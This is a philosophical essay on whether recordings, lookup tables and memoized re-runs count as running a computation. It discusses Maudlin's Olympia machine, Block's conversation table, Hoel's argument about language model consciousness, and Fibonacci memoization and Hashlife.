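Suppose that the program and tape are the ones for a toothache, and Olympia runs on the recorded tape. Sufficiency implies that Olympia has a toothache. Until the armature reaches the end, the only activity is the armature moving, water flowing, and latches opening and closing. The copies of Klara stand still, and their gear teeth need not even touch. Supervenience on activity therefore implies that the toothache depends on the armature's activity. But the armature would do the same without the copies, and necessity implies that the armature alone can't have a toothache. So at least one of the three claims is false.

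The full machine's activity differs slightly from the bare armature's, because only the full machine has latches to open. Maudlin deals with this difference in two further arguments that leave the latches in place.

In the *argument by addition*, someone runs Olympia once, resets it, and hangs a thin piece of metal between the frozen gear teeth in every copy of Klara. The metal touches nothing. But if a chain pulled out a wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer responds correctly to other tapes. Maudlin concludes that a computationalist must deny that the next run produces a toothache, although the added metal exerts no force on anything during the run.

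In the *argument by subtraction*, the chains rust while Olympia repeats the run. Eventually they become so weak that they would snap if they had to pull out the blocks. Nothing else about the runs changes at that point, but according to the computational theory the toothache should disappear. Maudlin asks how the system could "know" that the chains had become too weak.

Maudlin denies that the activity has changed simply because different counterfactuals are true. He uses Kevin Kelly's example of a deterministic pinball machine, in which a ball released from the same place at the same speed always follows the same path. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near, it still follows that path for the same reasons. The counterfactuals have changed, since a ball with a different initial push might have hit one of the missing pins, but no motion or transfer of energy has changed. Maudlin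 adds that if any difference can count as a difference in activity, even a dualist can accept supervenience on activity, by counting every change in the soul as a change in activity.

Maudlin also applies the point to brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a person's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firing. Between the periods, the brain lost a synapse that played no part in the recorded activity. He thinks the researchers should conclude that the person had the same experience both times, whereas a computationalist has to wonder whether the person was conscious at all the second time.

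This seems less damaging than Olympia. Many programs could each be sufficient for the same experience, and a brain with one synapse fewer may well run one of them. The metal in Olympia's gears, by contrast, disables almost the entire program at once.

### A lazy version of the two-bit machine

The two-bit machine shows how much can depend on idle parts. We can add a checker and a spare box to the taped box, whose tape repeats (0,1), (1,1), (1,0). At every tick, the checker compares the lamps with the current entry on the tape. If they match, the tape supplies the next state. If they don't, the checker permanently stops the tape and connects the lamps to the spare box, which has an XOR gate and continues from the state the lamps show.

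Suppose someone forces both lamps dark. The checker finds a mismatch, the XOR gate takes over, and the lamps stay dark, as the rule requires. If someone switches the lamps to another state in the cycle, the gate continues correctly from there. So the lazy box passes the test that the plain taped box failed, even though no current reaches its gate unless someone interferes.

Replacing the spare XOR gate with a NAND gate changes nothing about the undisturbed run. But if someone then forces the lamps dark, the box goes to (0,1). Which of the two rules the lazy box follows therefore depends entirely on a gate that has never switched. This isn't paradoxical, though it seems an odd way to build a computer. An engineer who had to say which machine the box was would be sensible to look at the unused gate.

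The oddness comes in only if we add that the XOR machine feels something and the NAND machine doesn't.

### Whether the tape has to cause anything

One obvious way to save computationalism is to deny that Olympia runs the program. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, does so by requiring a computation's input to be an active cause of the computational activity. When Klara reads a trough, the contents trigger one set of movements or another. The water in Olympia's troughs has no such effect on the armature. Without the floats and chains, the armature would move the same way whatever the troughs contained. If Olympia isn't computing on this tape, the sufficiency condition doesn't apply to it, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

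Olympia's water does have some effect, though. Once the latch opens, the water in a full trough holds the float up. If the trough had been empty, the float would have fallen and the armature would have stopped. The contents of the tape are therefore part of the reason the armature continues. But the water only prevents an interruption, and an empty trough doesn't hold anything up. Barnes's word "active" seems to distinguish preventing an interruption from producing the next step.

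The lazy two-bit box has no input, so the condition would have to apply to the current state. The checker reads the lamps, but a match only lets the tape continue, and the tape supplies the next state. In the original box, the gate combines the two lamps' values to produce the next state.

Maudlin can point out that Barnes's condition isn't in the machine table. Klara and Olympia have the same table, so anyone who accepts the condition agrees that having the right program and going through the right states isn't enough. Maudlin ends by suggesting that if a mind requires a certain program, the system's physical activity must directly support the program's counterfactual relations. He regards this requirement as an addition to computationalism, while Barnes regards it as part of what computing means.

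The choice of words doesn't matter much for a theory of consciousness, which can accept Klara's toothache and reject Olympia's under either wording. It matters more for what counts as a run. On Barnes's condition, a system can have all the right dispositions and go through all the right states without running the computation.

### Multiplying by zero

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Hardcastle argues that Maudlin has confused a program with the particular computations it carries out. Hardcastle's example is a water machine that multiplies the levels in its tanks but only ever has to multiply by zero, so all it does is pull plugs. Anyone watching it would think it computed a constant function. To make it a multiplier, the builder must add tanks and floats for other numbers, and these parts never do anything.

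By Maudlin's reasoning, the plug-pulling part multiplies only when the idle tanks are present, even though the activity is the same either way. Nobody would conclude from this that a computational theory of multiplication is impossible. Hardcastle argues that multiplying depends only on current activity, while running a multiplication program also depends on what the machine would do with other numbers.

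This is a good account of what goes wrong when someone uses Olympia to argue against computation itself. Multiplication programs do depend on idle parts, and that isn't mysterious. The account is less helpful with toothaches. The multiplication example has no counterpart to the claim about 12:05, because nobody believed that a machine's current activity determines *which program it has*.

Hardcastle identifies a particular conscious state, such as a toothache, with producing the appropriate output for a given input. On this view, the bare armature has the toothache because it produces that output, but it isn't a *conscious system* because it wouldn't respond appropriately under other conditions. Hardcastle also accepts that if the wind briefly blew the leaves in a yard into an arrangement that matched a person's brain state on waking, the leaves would briefly have that person's experience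 without being a conscious system.

So Hardcastle keeps supervenience on activity and gives up the necessity condition. Maudlin thinks this "would tear the guts out" of the idea that minds arise from complex computation, and here he has a strong case. Hardcastle grants that any number of algorithms can produce the same output from the same input. Chalmers's exhaustive prime-checker and his automaton that always outputs zero both return 0 for the input 7. If only the input and output mattered to an experience, the computation between them, including the checking, would be irrelevant to it.

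Hardcastle also remarks that the armature responds to the rods and barriers, since it pulls a plug where a rod sticks out and does nothing where a barrier covers the trough. But the builder placed the rods and barriers to match the recorded run, so they are the recording. The data on the tape are the water levels, and the armature does not respond to them.

The mailing-list post *RE: Consciousness is information?* suggests another way the bare armature might count as running the computation. We could define a computation by the causal relations among the events that actually happened, ignoring what would have happened otherwise. It is then not obvious that the armature and its troughs can't match a complex pattern of such relations. This definition is attractive because it makes idle machinery irrelevant. But it may do little to show that the armature runs the computation, because the two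 machines also differ in their actual causal relations. The water that Klara reads helps cause Klara's next movement, while the water under the armature has no such effect on the armature.

### Programs that work for only some inputs

In his 2008 paper, Klein also proposed a solution to the tension he described between activity and structure. On his dispositional theory of implementation, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. The theory requires no extra structure, so a system can implement a program running on some inputs without being able to handle every possible input.

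If someone removed every gear that doesn't move while Klara runs the toothache tape, Klara would no longer run its program under the usual counterfactual requirement, because it would fail on most other tapes. On Klein's account, the remaining gears would still run the program on this tape, and adding or removing idle gears makes no difference to that. Klein's account therefore removes the conflict with supervenience on activity, at least for ordinary machines.

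The drawback is that we can no longer always say which complete program is running. Suppose the XOR box and the NAND box both have a fault that would break them at (0,0), and neither ever reaches that state. Each then works only on the three states where the rules agree. It may be reasonable to accept this, since two machines that can follow only the shared part of two rules are perhaps both running just that part.

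Olympia is a harder case for the dispositional account than Klara without its spare gears. If we let a program work on fewer and fewer inputs, we eventually reach machines that work on only one, such as the armature. To exclude the armature, we have to look at how the moving parts behave. What the float detects in the trough determines how Klara's moving gears turn, but not how the armature's parts move. This brings back something like Barnes's condition, now applied to the moving parts.

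In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein argues that machines which merely reproduce a series of preset changes belong with O-machines, or oracle machines, even if they would behave like Turing machines in other circumstances. An O-machine, an idea of Alan Turing's, is a Turing machine with one additional basic operation that answers a certain type of question. The program can call on this "oracle" but doesn't specify how the oracle finds its answers. On Klein's view, Olympia still computes, but its architecture differs from Klara's, so arguments about Turing machines don't necessarily apply to it. Standish describes the oracle in this case as the stored output of a Turing computation.

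Klein's reason is that an architecture's basic operations are the smallest places where we can intervene. If we alter Klara's clockwork so that it writes 1 instead of 0 whenever it reads 0 in a certain state, the change affects every step at which that instruction applies. No single adjustment to Olympia's row of troughs has the same effect, because the builder set each rod and barrier separately. We would have to adjust the trough at every step where the instruction applied, and then alter all the frozen copies of Klara too.

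That difference between the machines is real, and it shows why tests that change only the data can miss something. But Maudlin stated sufficiency in terms of a program, and he could say that Klein has given up that version by adding a requirement about architecture. Many computationalists would gladly add it. Some formal definitions of implementation require a computation's states to have separate parts for a similar reason, so that the machine's organization is part of what it computes.

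### What the idle parts are doing

Mallah accepts that parts which never act can matter to consciousness, and tries to make this less surprising. An idle component still obeys physical laws, such as force equals mass times acceleration, even when the forces on it cancel and it stays still. It therefore has "if-then" properties throughout the run. Mallah contrasts this with a component that just sits there and has no interesting functional properties. He thinks the intuition that such "if-then" relationships matter to a mind can counter Maudlin's intuition that idle machinery can't.

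Maudlin can accept that Olympia's copies have these properties. The pins that the ball never reaches have them too, and so does the metal between the gears. He asks how these properties could affect a toothache when they affect nothing else in the run. Mallah's observation gives a physical basis to the undisputed claim that the copies help determine Olympia's program, but the only support for extending that claim to experience is the intuition opposed to Maudlin's.

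Mallah's treatment of interference is more useful. He considers a computer in a "straightjacket", with an external monitor that would correct any departure from a prescribed sequence. The computer never departs from it, so the monitor does nothing, like the clamp that never injects current. Mallah says we should leave the monitor out of the mapping and treat its actions as a fixed sequence of inputs. The computer then runs a computation closely related to the original one and would presumably have the same experience.

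He allows the same for some computations that would halt if given other inputs, as when a fuse would blow if a computer entered certain states. The metal in the gears might therefore seem harmless, since it would jam Olympia only on a different tape. But Mallah adds a warning about trivial computations. Suppose that one row of switches holds an input and another happens to hold the right answer for it. For any other input, a man named Bob would come by, work out the answer and set the output switches, but he isn't needed for this one. Mallah denies that these switches do anything close to the original computation, because any bits anywhere could serve as the prepared answer.

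An Olympia with jammed copies is much like the switches without Bob, because its answers are prepared for only one tape and the only machinery that could work out others is blocked. On Mallah's view, then, the metal probably makes a difference to whether the computation runs, and he has to accept that a piece of metal can end a toothache even though nothing touches it. This result doesn't apply to a normal computer with a monitor or a fuse, because its working parts still do the computing.

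Maloney (1999), in a mailing-list post titled *Re: Implementation*, goes further and rejects Maudlin's supervenience thesis. He argues that to find out which program a system runs, one must consider the whole system, including parts that happen not to interact during the run. He also complains that Olympia uses the same trick Maudlin banned, because its row of troughs, like the minute-by-minute states of the rock, contains information about one particular run.

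The comparison with the rock is partly fair, because the order of the troughs and the placing of the rods come from the recorded run. But the rock's states depend on labels that someone chose, while Olympia's armature physically fills and drains troughs, and its copies would take over if needed. Maloney is right that the whole system determines the program. If he infers from this that the whole system also determines the toothache, he is relying on computationalism, which Maudlin is questioning.

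Rejecting supervenience on activity also weakens an argument that computationalists often use. They ask us to imagine replacing a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that pass on the same signals, and to agree that the mind would survive. Maudlin notes that this argument appeals to the idea that only the pattern of activity matters. Someone who thinks an untouched piece of metal can switch off a mind can't be as confident that a mind would survive having its neurons replaced.

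### The idle parts in other branches

Standish suggests that the copies of Klara may not be idle. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If this is true, then in some branches Olympia's tape has different contents, a float moves, and a copy of Klara starts. This applies even to a program without input, since noise or a hardware error will put the machine into other states in some branches. Across the multiverse, then, a machine with working copies behaves differently from one with jammed copies.

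This reply answers the argument as stated, because the two machines no longer have the same total activity. But it implies that a toothache here depends on gears turning in a branch that has no noticeable effect on this one, and Maudlin's puzzle about the untouched metal was about exactly that sort of dependence. He could also move Olympia to a world without branches, much as he sets aside subatomic motion in the pinball machine by imagining a world of solid, inert matter, where the example works just as well. The physics of our world can't help a computationalist who believes that the right program produces a mind in any possible world, though it might help one who claims this only as a law of our world.

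Standish doesn't think the reply rescues the ordinary materialist picture. A multiverse contains at least all possible human experiences, and Marchal's larger argument already implies that in such a universe the particular hardware explains nothing about what we observe.

In another reply, which doesn't need other branches, Standish suggests that a computation may be conscious only if it receives inputs from a non-computational environment. A program running on fixed data would then have no experiences. Standish answers the apparent counterexample of dreams by pointing out that a dreaming brain processes random noise from its own synapses.

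It is hard to see why the source of the noise should matter this much. Suppose we record a dreaming brain's synaptic noise, then run the same brain again with the recorded noise in place of fresh noise. Every neuron still responds to what it receives, and the firing is the same as before. On Standish's proposal, the dream would presumably be missing from the second run because its input is now a fixed list, even though that run executes the same computation again.

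### Having a program and using it

Olympia is a serious problem for anyone who believes both that running the right program is enough for an experience and that present activity determines the experience. The necessity condition rules out the easy answer that the armature felt the toothache all along. Every reply has to give up or amend at least one of these three claims.

Which program is running is a different question, because nothing like the toothache at 12:05 requires its answer to depend only on what is happening now. Programmers assume the answer also depends on idle parts, and Maudlin agrees. He grants that the metal in the gears changes Olympia's dispositions, and he regards having a program as a matter of dispositions. Dung and Kersten, in an article on whether conventional silicon systems could be conscious, criticise several proposed limits on implementation for confusing intuitions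 about implementation with intuitions about consciousness. Reactions to Olympia can easily involve the same confusion.

Maudlin tries to extend his argument beyond experience. He admits that intelligence and understanding are more dispositional than toothaches, but says they are displayed in particular acts. Suppose that Olympia solves a problem by moving the armature. A computationalist would have to say that Olympia solved it intelligently if the pieces of metal were out of the way but stupidly if they were in place, even though it produced the same solution in the same way.

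A comparison with students suggests that neither description is right. In an exam, one student writes down a memorized proof and would be lost if the question changed. Another could work out the proof but writes it down from memory. The second student has an ability that the first lacks, but didn't use it in the exam. Olympia is like the second student when it has its working copies, and like the first when the metal is in place. The idle parts determine whether Olympia has the program, but they don't make the armature's movements an exercise of it.

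If an implementing system runs a program simply by passing through the right states, Olympia runs Klara's program on the recorded tape. Someone who thinks a run must also apply the rule at each step will side with Barnes and say that Olympia has the program but doesn't use it until a float moves.

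## Does a lookup table with the right outputs run the computation?

Changing the input can expose a recording but not a lookup table, which gives the right output for every input it lists. Suppose the student who memorized a proof had instead memorized an answer to every question the examiners could set. No exam would distinguish this student from one who can work out proofs. Anyone who denies that a table runs the computation therefore needs a reason other than its outputs.

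### How much one lookup replaces

This version of the two-bit machine has an input bit u instead of the skip button. At each step, the new a is still the old b, but the new b is now a XOR b XOR u. The transition table again has eight rows, shown here in two columns.

| State (a, b) | Next state if u = 0 | Next state if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
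| (1,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |

Suppose a box uses a lookup table instead of an XOR gate. At every tick, it reads its lamps and its input, finds the matching entry in the table, and sets the lamps to the state listed there. It goes through the two-bit machine's states in the right order, and if someone forces the lamps into another state, it continues correctly from there. The table is the machine's rule written out in full, so the box seems to be running the machine.

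A history table leaves out the machine's states. Suppose the machine starts at (0,1) and receives ten inputs, and we only want to know whether lamp b is lit at the end. A table of final outputs needs 2^10 = 1,024 rows, each with a string of ten inputs and a 0 or 1. If someone sets all ten inputs at once on a row of switches, the device makes a single lookup, and nothing in it passes through (1,1) or (1,0).

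This table also fits other computations. Under the rule, lamp b ends up lit exactly when an even number of the first, third, fourth, sixth, seventh, ninth and tenth inputs are 1. The other three inputs cancel out. A clerk who counted the 1s among those seven inputs would therefore fill in the same 1,024 rows without using anything like lamp a. So nothing in the finished table makes a lookup a run of the two-bit machine rather than of the clerk's method.

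Whether a lookup table runs the computation depends on how much of the computation a single lookup replaces. Using lookups can't by itself rule out computing, because an XOR gate behaves exactly like a table with four rows, and some chips (field-programmable gate arrays) build their logic out of small stored tables.

| What one lookup replaces | Rows | What the device still goes through |
|---|---|---|
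| One XOR gate | 4 | Every state, and the value of a XOR b within each step |
| One step | 8 | Every state |
| Two steps | 16 | Every other state |
| Ten steps from any state | 4,096 | The first state and the last |
| Ten steps from (0,1), keeping only lamp b | 1,024 | The final output |

Which lookup tables run the two-bit machine's computation depends on how finely we specify that computation. If the specification includes the value of a XOR b before u comes in, even the eight-row table omits that value. If it includes only the lamps' states, the eight-row table omits nothing, but the sixteen-row table still skips half the run.

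In a mailing-list post, Lee Corbin (2008) took a stricter view, at least about consciousness. He described a table that uses the current state as the address of the next one, and denied that it would be conscious even if it looked like a conscious computation from the outside. His example was the Game of Life. The rule for one cell depends on nine cells, so it fits in a table of 512 rows that works for a board of any size. A table that uses the whole board as its address, however, needs 2^100 rows, or about 10^30, for a ten-by-ten board.

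Both tables produce every generation correctly. But one lookup in the large table replaces a hundred applications of the rule, and no part of the device works out any individual cell's next state. Someone who thinks the computation consists of cells responding to their neighbours could reasonably accept that the small table runs it but deny that the large one does.

### Block's conversation machine

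The best-known history table stores conversations. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined it taking the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block wanted to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. He phrased the view in terms of a *capacity* to protect it from the usual counterexamples. A paralysed person still has the capacity to reply sensibly, and so does an intelligent person who pretends to be stupid. It is much harder to imagine something that has the capacity without being intelligent, because faking intelligence perfectly seems to require having it.

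Block's counterexample starts from the finite set of all strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A large team of programmers selects every string in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the selected strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. In a smaller version, the programmers choose one reply to each thing the judge might say and arrange the remarks and replies as a branching tree.

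This machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. How the machine would have replied to other questions doesn't distinguish it from an intelligent speaker, because those replies would be sensible too.

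One can accept much less than this and still deny that the machine runs Aunt Bertha's computation. The machine does run *a* computation, since it compares strings and fetches sentences. But if the judge asked for 347 + 702, Aunt Bertha would presumably add the digits and carry, whereas the machine would do the same sort of search it does for a remark about the weather.

Such a table would need an enormous number of rows. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1000, or about 10^1431, ways to type a thousand keystrokes, which is less than a page of text. Block estimated 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, assuming that it contains a hundred twenty-word sentences and that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of that length. He acknowledged that this is more than the number of particles in the universe.

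### Where the answers came from

Someone or something has to fill the table, and perhaps the thinking happens then. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) makes this argument in *GAZP vs. GLUT* about a giant lookup table, or GLUT, that replaces a human brain. The body controlled by the table talks about its inner life and writes philosophy papers about consciousness. A table that contained such papers for no reason would be an incredible coincidence, so Yudkowsky asks where they came from.

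The obvious way to make the table is to run a computational model of a brain on every possible input and record the outputs. Yudkowsky points out that this would create an unimaginable number of people, most of whom would go mad because their inputs made no sense. The table is then like a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness only because a person is speaking on the other end.

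Filling the two-bit machine's 1,024-row table takes 10,240 steps if we run the box separately for each row, or 2,046 if we save the intermediate states and continue from them. The box applies its rule at each step, but nothing applies it when someone later looks up an answer. The computation therefore took place when the table was filled, even for input strings that nobody ever looks up.

This explains well why the table is right, but it doesn't apply to every table with the same rows. The clerk's method produces an identical table without ever running the two-bit machine. If a lookup counts as a run because of where the table came from, then of two identical devices doing the same thing, one runs the computation and the other doesn't, only because the clerk made the other's table.

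A table could also arise by chance, if someone filled each of the 1,024 rows by tossing a coin and got every answer right. The odds against this are about 10^308 to 1. Yudkowsky first suspects that such stories involve a hidden selection. If someone generates many random tables and keeps the correct one, the process that recognizes it must somehow have the right answers. This is a good point, because picking one table out of the 2^1024 possible ones takes 1,024 bits, the same number as writing the table out.

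If the philosopher insists that the table arose by pure luck, Yudkowsky replies that the improbability now comes from the philosopher, who chose this table for the thought experiment. That may be a fair point about the philosopher, but it isn't evidence about the table. Yudkowsky eventually considers a table that really did arise by chance, and he thinks it wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

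Block agrees about intelligence. In a note, he says a conversation machine produced by a cosmic accident would be as unintelligent as one that programmers had built. It would not echo anyone's thoughts, but its processing would be just as elementary.

Looking up a row in the lucky table involves the same events as looking up that row in a table made by running the box. If the first lookup isn't a run of the two-bit machine, the second isn't either. We can learn from the table's origin whether the computation ran earlier, and how often, but whether it is running now depends on what happens during the lookup.

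### Does the size matter?

One reply to Block is that his machine could never exist. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, calculates that physical limits on storing and transmitting information would let such a machine pass a Turing Test of at most a few seconds.

The problem is that each additional input doubles the number of rows in the history table, while adding only one step to the two-bit box's work. Computer scientists distinguish *polynomial* growth, which is proportional to a fixed power of the input's length, from *exponential* growth, where each extra unit of length multiplies the total by a fixed factor. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers should take this distinction more seriously, and he uses a lookup table to show why.

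People judge one another to be conscious after a fairly short exchange, for which Aaronson generously allows 10^20 bits. A finite table could list what a person would do next after every possible conversation of that length. The table wouldn't fit in the observable universe, but because it is finite, a computer program could in principle pass the same test. So someone who thinks no computer could ever pass has to argue that every successful program would, like the table, need an astronomical amount of time, memory or code. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little prospect of a proof.

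Aaronson also describes a reply that several writers have given to John Searle, who argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. These writers say that Searle encourages us to imagine something as simple as a giant table, which is a philosophical fiction. To explain how a compact program could pass, they argue, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts, learns and reasons. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting because it would make the difference between polynomial and exponential growth important to whether something has a mind, but he is reluctant to take a position.

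The reply is a good guide to what is inside a machine. A small device that copes with long, unpredictable conversations can't be using a history table. It has to reuse the same parts, as the two-bit box reuses its XOR gate. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes the related point that a giant table is merely an example of how enough memory can reduce computing to a minimum.

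But Block was arguing about what intelligence *is*, so he thinks it is enough that his machine is logically possible. He also considers a suggestion, which he credits to Daniel Dennett, to build the complaint about size into the definition, so that intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that anyone who accepts this definition concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on internal processing as well as behaviour. He adds that human brains might not avoid the explosion either, but only postpone it long enough to get through a human life.

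A machine that avoids the combinatorial explosion might still not be intelligent. Block imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation needn't require a bigger machine. He thinks this computer arguably isn't intelligent, though he admits he has only sketched the argument. Many computationalists would disagree, because the simulation, unlike the conversation table, goes through your brain's states step by step.

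The ten-input table is a simpler reason to doubt that size settles the matter. Its answers take up 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, which would fit on practically any chip. If looking up a row in it isn't a run of the two-bit machine, the table's size can't be the reason. Size grows exponentially only across a series of tables for longer and longer inputs, and each of those tables has a definite size. Aaronson notices a similar difficulty with the Turing test, since it isn't clear that extending a test based on human conversation to unlimited lengths makes sense.

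### An unrolled program

Drew McDermott thinks people dismiss the conversation table too quickly. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he estimates that even if the judge may type only 500 characters per turn, nearly all of them in common words, there are 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs at each turn. The volume of the observable universe is about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, the smallest units physicists use. He still accepts for the sake of argument that Block's table exists, and asks how it came to exist and what it really is.

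McDermott rules out Block's story about the programmers. If an actor secretly answers the judge's questions live, that is obviously cheating. A huge troupe of actors could instead prepare a reply to every question the judge might ask next, and a device could play back the one that fits. The judge would still be talking to an actor, with a slight delay. The actors could work two questions ahead, then three, and finally prepare the whole conversation in advance. McDermott finds no step in this series at which it stops being cheating.

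Block had already named a difference between a two-way radio and his lookup table, and it applies at the end of the series. Over a radio, the questions reach the person who thinks up the answers, but the judge's questions never reach the programmers who wrote Block's table. The actors who work three questions ahead still hear most of the conversation, while those who prepare everything in advance hear none of it. The table therefore differs from a radio in more than its delay, though that may not make it intelligent.

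McDermott offers a better way to make the table. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a computational model of Aunt Bertha. The model can only go through a finite number of states in an hour, so an automatic procedure could rewrite it as an enormous tree with a branch for everything the judge might type, and nobody would have to act out the conversations. McDermott regards this tree as an optimized version of the model. He argues that if we would attribute thoughts to the original model, we should attribute them to the optimized one too, so we can't assume from the start that the table is unintelligent.

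We can try this on the two-bit machine by unrolling ten steps into a tree. A pointer starts at the top and moves left for an input of 0 and right for an input of 1. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 points, and each one corresponds to the state the machine would be in after the inputs that lead to it. For instance, from every point above the bottom row that corresponds to (0,1), an input of 0 moves the pointer to a point that corresponds to (1,1). If we merged all the points that correspond to the same state, we would be left with four points and eight arrows, which is the transition table.

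McDermott is right that a tree can be more than a list of answers, because a device that follows the branches as the inputs come in has intermediate states that are missing from a device that receives all ten inputs and makes a single lookup.

The tree fits the clerk's count just as well. Each point in it stands for a complete sequence of inputs so far. That sequence also determines the clerk's running count, so every point corresponds to a count as well as to a state of the lamps. The pointer's positions correspond in the same way to the states of any deterministic machine that has a known starting state and takes the same inputs. If the machines also give the same outputs, the tree provides no basis for choosing between them.

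This undermines the step from the model to its optimized version. Unrolling either Chalmers's prime-checker or his automaton that always outputs zero, and keeping only the outputs, would produce the same tree of zeros. If the tree counts as doing the prime-checker's work because it is an optimized prime-checker, it equally counts as doing only what the other automaton does. A tree of Aunt Bertha's replies would have the same problem if a duller program could produce the same replies. McDermott could deny that a duller program could do so, but his argument would then rest on a claim about what it takes to hold a conversation, and the tree would add nothing to that claim.

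The tree also has no separate part for lamp a. Changing a while leaving b alone would mean moving the pointer to another branch. Definitions of implementation that require each part of the state to have its own physical counterpart therefore exclude the tree.

### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) uses a lookup table in an argument about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hoel asks what a testable scientific theory of consciousness could look like.

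A theory makes predictions from a system's internal workings, and researchers check them against what the system says and does. Suppose they replace the system with one that works differently but gives the same outputs. If the theory's prediction changes, it conflicts with the evidence, because the outputs haven't changed. Hoel holds that a theory with such mismatches in every case is false. If a theory always makes the same prediction for the same outputs, he calls it trivial, because no experiment could count against it.

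The rest of the argument depends on a chain of replacements:

- A language model that has finished training computes a fixed function from input text to output.
- By a mathematical result called the universal approximation theorem, a neural network with a single, very wide hidden layer can match that function as closely as one likes.
- A lookup table can list everything this network does.

Hoel argues that a theory could imply that the table is conscious only because of its outputs, which would make the theory trivial. A theory that implies that the language model is conscious but the table isn't must rely on some property that changes along the chain, and the replacements then make its predictions fail. He concludes that no testable, non-trivial theory can imply that such a model is conscious. If a theory of that kind is true, the model isn't conscious.

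Hoel's argument requires that the table not run the model's computation, since the replacements are a problem for a theory only if the systems work differently inside. His argument is also only as strong as the claim that outputs are the sole evidence. If we found out that a chatbot was looking up every reply in a table, most of us would change our minds about what its replies showed, as Block does. Both the evidence and the predictions would then change along the chain of replacements.

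Hoel considers several other replies, including accepting a trivial theory, such as one that counts anything as conscious if it behaves as if it is. Another reply is to test theories only on humans and ignore the replacements, but Hoel answers that a language model's behaviour would then be no evidence that it is conscious. Julian (2026) disputes the premise about the table in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*. He claims that a true lookup table of the required size could never be built, and that anything we could build to do its job would have to be conscious.

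The argument might also imply that people aren't conscious, because a table could list their responses too. Hoel answers that people never stop learning. A fixed table always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't replace someone whose response to the same question changes over time. He anticipates the objection that a table could receive the whole history along with the latest input, and says such a table isn't a proper replacement because it takes a different kind of input from the original. He says the same of language models, which receive the entire conversation again at every turn.

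Block's tree is a problem for this answer. It receives one sentence at a time, as a person does, and keeps its place by moving down a branch. If the judge asks the same question twice, the tree can output an answer the first time and a complaint about the repetition the second time, so it isn't a static system by Hoel's definition. If moving down a branch counts as learning, a table can learn, and Hoel needs another difference between the table and a person. If it doesn't count, a table could still replace a person in any test of limited length.

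## Does a re-run that reuses stored results count?

Recordings and history tables never apply the original rule. Many ordinary programs apply their rule in some places and fetch saved results in others, so part of a run can be computation while another part is close to playback.

The usual technique is memoization, in which a function stores each result under a *key*, normally the input that produced it. On each call, the function first looks for the key in the store. If the key is there (a *hit*), the function returns the saved result and does nothing else. If it isn't (a *miss*), the function computes the result, saves it under the key and returns it.

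The key has to include everything the result depends on. For the two-bit machine with an input bit, that means a, b and u. Suppose the key left out u, and the box had once gone from (1,1) to (1,0) with u = 0. The box would then fetch (1,0) every time it returned to (1,1), even when u was 1 and the lamps should have stayed as they were.

### From 177 calls to one

Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, starting from fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. A function can compute any later one by calling itself twice and returning fib(n−1) + fib(n−2). This plain version takes 177 calls to find that fib(10) is 55, because it works out the same numbers repeatedly. It calls fib(8) twice, fib(5) eight times and fib(2) 34 times.

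A memoized version that starts with an empty store needs only 19 calls. The call to fib(10) leads to fib(9), then fib(8), and so on down to fib(1) and fib(0), and all 11 of these calls are misses. On the way back up, each call from fib(3) to fib(10) looks up one more value that is already in the store, which makes 8 hits. The program does 9 additions, where the plain version does 88.

If someone then requests fib(10) again and the store is still there, the program makes one call, finds 55 and adds nothing.

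Whether the 19-call run is a run of the original computation depends on how we specify that computation. If we specify it as the tree of 177 calls, the memoized program doesn't run it, because it never works out fib(8) a second time. If we specify it as adding the last two numbers until we reach the tenth, the memoized program does run it, because it does each of the nine different additions once, in order, and skips only repetitions.

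The single fetch is harder to defend, because it involves no addition. The program could still work out a number that isn't in its store. If asked for fib(11), it would fetch fib(10) and fib(9) and add them to get 89. But it didn't use that ability when it returned 55, much as Olympia doesn't use its copies of Klara on the recorded tape.

### A collision in a thousand places

Hashlife, which Gosper described in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984), applies memoization to the Game of Life. In each step, a cell affects only its immediate neighbours, so a 4 × 4 block of cells determines its central 2 × 2 cells one step later, whatever surrounds it. An 8 × 8 block determines its central 4 × 4 cells two steps later, a 16 × 16 block determines its central 8 × 8 cells four steps later, and so on.

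The program represents each large block by pointers to its four quadrants. Instead of creating a block with the same quadrants as an existing one, it reuses the existing one. Each block can also store its *result*, the later state of its centre, so the block's contents serve as the key to the saved result.

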